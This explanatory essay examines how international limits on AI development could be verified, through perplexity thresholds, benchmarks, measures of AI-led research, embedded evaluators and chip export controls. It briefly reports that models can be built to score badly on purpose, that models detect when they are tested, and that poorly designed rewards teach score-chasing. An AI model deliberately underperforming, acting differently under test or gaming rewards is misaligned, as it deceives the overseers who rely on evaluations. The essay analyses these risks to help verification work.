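A rule could limit what a model can do, however little computation it took. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested a common limit of this kind. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

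OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the models went from choosing among about 2.7 options to about 2.2. Although this change is small, OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not set a first limit or a date.

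Pachocki admits four faults in perplexity as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so an inspector would need a common set of test texts that no developer had trained on.

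The third fault is the most damaging to a limit. Kaplan compared loss with an index that combines many tests of finished models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

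A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, a much more capable model. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could evade the limit by building a capable model that deliberately scores badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than none and could be part of a wider system.

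Tests of the finished model measure something closer to what matters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many tests into one scale and to detect sudden acceleration. But tests run out of questions that are hard enough for good models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. A rule with a 20-hour threshold could not have been applied to such an uncertain estimate. METR has since added harder tasks.

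Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a company facing a limit would have reason to make its model look weaker. Test scores are therefore better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

### How much of the research AI does

A speed limit on self-improvement requires a measure of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic reported in September that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. OpenAI instead measures effort, reporting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work (Fortune, 2026).

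Nobody can tell from these two numbers which company is closer to automating its research. An agent's workday might produce a breakthrough or useless code, and a company can change its percentage by dividing its work into tasks differently. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly criticizes OpenAI's safety framework, which treats much faster "generational improvement" over several months as a critical danger but doesn't define a generation or specify the number of months.

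Computing budgets are easier to audit. Anthropic calculated that 6% of the computation it used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). An auditor could check such a figure against the company's data center records if everyone agreed on what counts as safety work.

### Evaluators inside the company

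Embedded evaluators can read internal records and question employees, so they can see much of what chip counts and test scores don't show. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

METR's investigation at Anthropic gives some idea of what outside evaluators could find, although it was separate from the embedded program that Anthropic has since started. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the company's public risk report understated how fast development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

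Some of this acceleration shows up only in unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three such models, which Anthropic built in August, September and November, and 凤凰网 reports that the last is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the best model the company has released. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such hidden progress makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

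Anthropic removed some of METR's more detailed estimates from the published report. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a fair concern, but the omission means outsiders have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust. A rival government would be much less willing to do that, and it is the party Anthropic would least want to show the evidence.

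Evaluators would also have to make difficult judgments about what counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt, as safety work, from its 14-day wait. An evaluator could review those decisions, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators station examiners full-time in the largest banks, with a legal right to see the books. In 2012, one regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost more than $6 billion on complex trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had kept important information from the regulator, which had also missed warning signs. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank did find problems, but 31 of their findings were unresolved when the bank failed in 2023. AI evaluators are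 in a weaker position than bank examiners, because so far they have only the access and influence that companies choose to give them, and they can't inspect a laboratory they don't know exists.

### What chip controls have shown

US export controls test whether a government can track AI chips when people are determined to evade it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for 14 data centers of the size at which satellites start to miss them. The wide range also shows how little outsiders know about where the chips went.

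Export controls on chips are hard to enforce, partly because chips often pass through several resellers. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia knows that the reseller plans to divert the chips. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

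Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in foreign data centers instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is really renting the chips, but a customer can hide its identity by renting through another company. Cloud audits could help, but officials don't use them for enforcement yet.

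The chip controls still seem to slow developers down, despite their gaps. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. A treaty on dangerous capabilities would need fewer gaps than the chip controls have.

A treaty might work better than these controls because China would have agreed to it and could police its own companies. It might also work worse, since a government that decided to cheat could hide far more than a smuggler can.

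### What inspectors could confirm today

| Restraint | Possible now, with the company's cooperation | Needs development | No known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a few dangerous uses | Checking whether a model refuses forbidden requests | Spotting customers who disguise their purpose | Watching what people do with downloaded models |
| Shared testing before release | Repeating agreed tests on the released model | Tests that models don't recognize as tests | Proving that a model has no undiscovered dangerous ability |
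| Speed limit on AI that improves AI | Checking when a declared model enters use and who uses it | A common measure of how much AI speeds up research | Separating safety research from capability research in every case |
| General slowdown | Inspecting the largest data centers and counting new chips | Devices that confirm what chips are doing without exposing secrets | Ruling out small hidden sites, or stopping the spread of better algorithms |

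Better algorithms are the hardest item in this table to control. Researchers can develop many of them with few chips and can carry the ideas in their heads to another company or country. Governments could start inspecting the largest data centers fairly soon, but each improvement in algorithms reduces what those inspections cover. If the computing power needed to train a given model falls tenfold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips this year will need 10,000 next year, and the data center may be too small for satellites to find.
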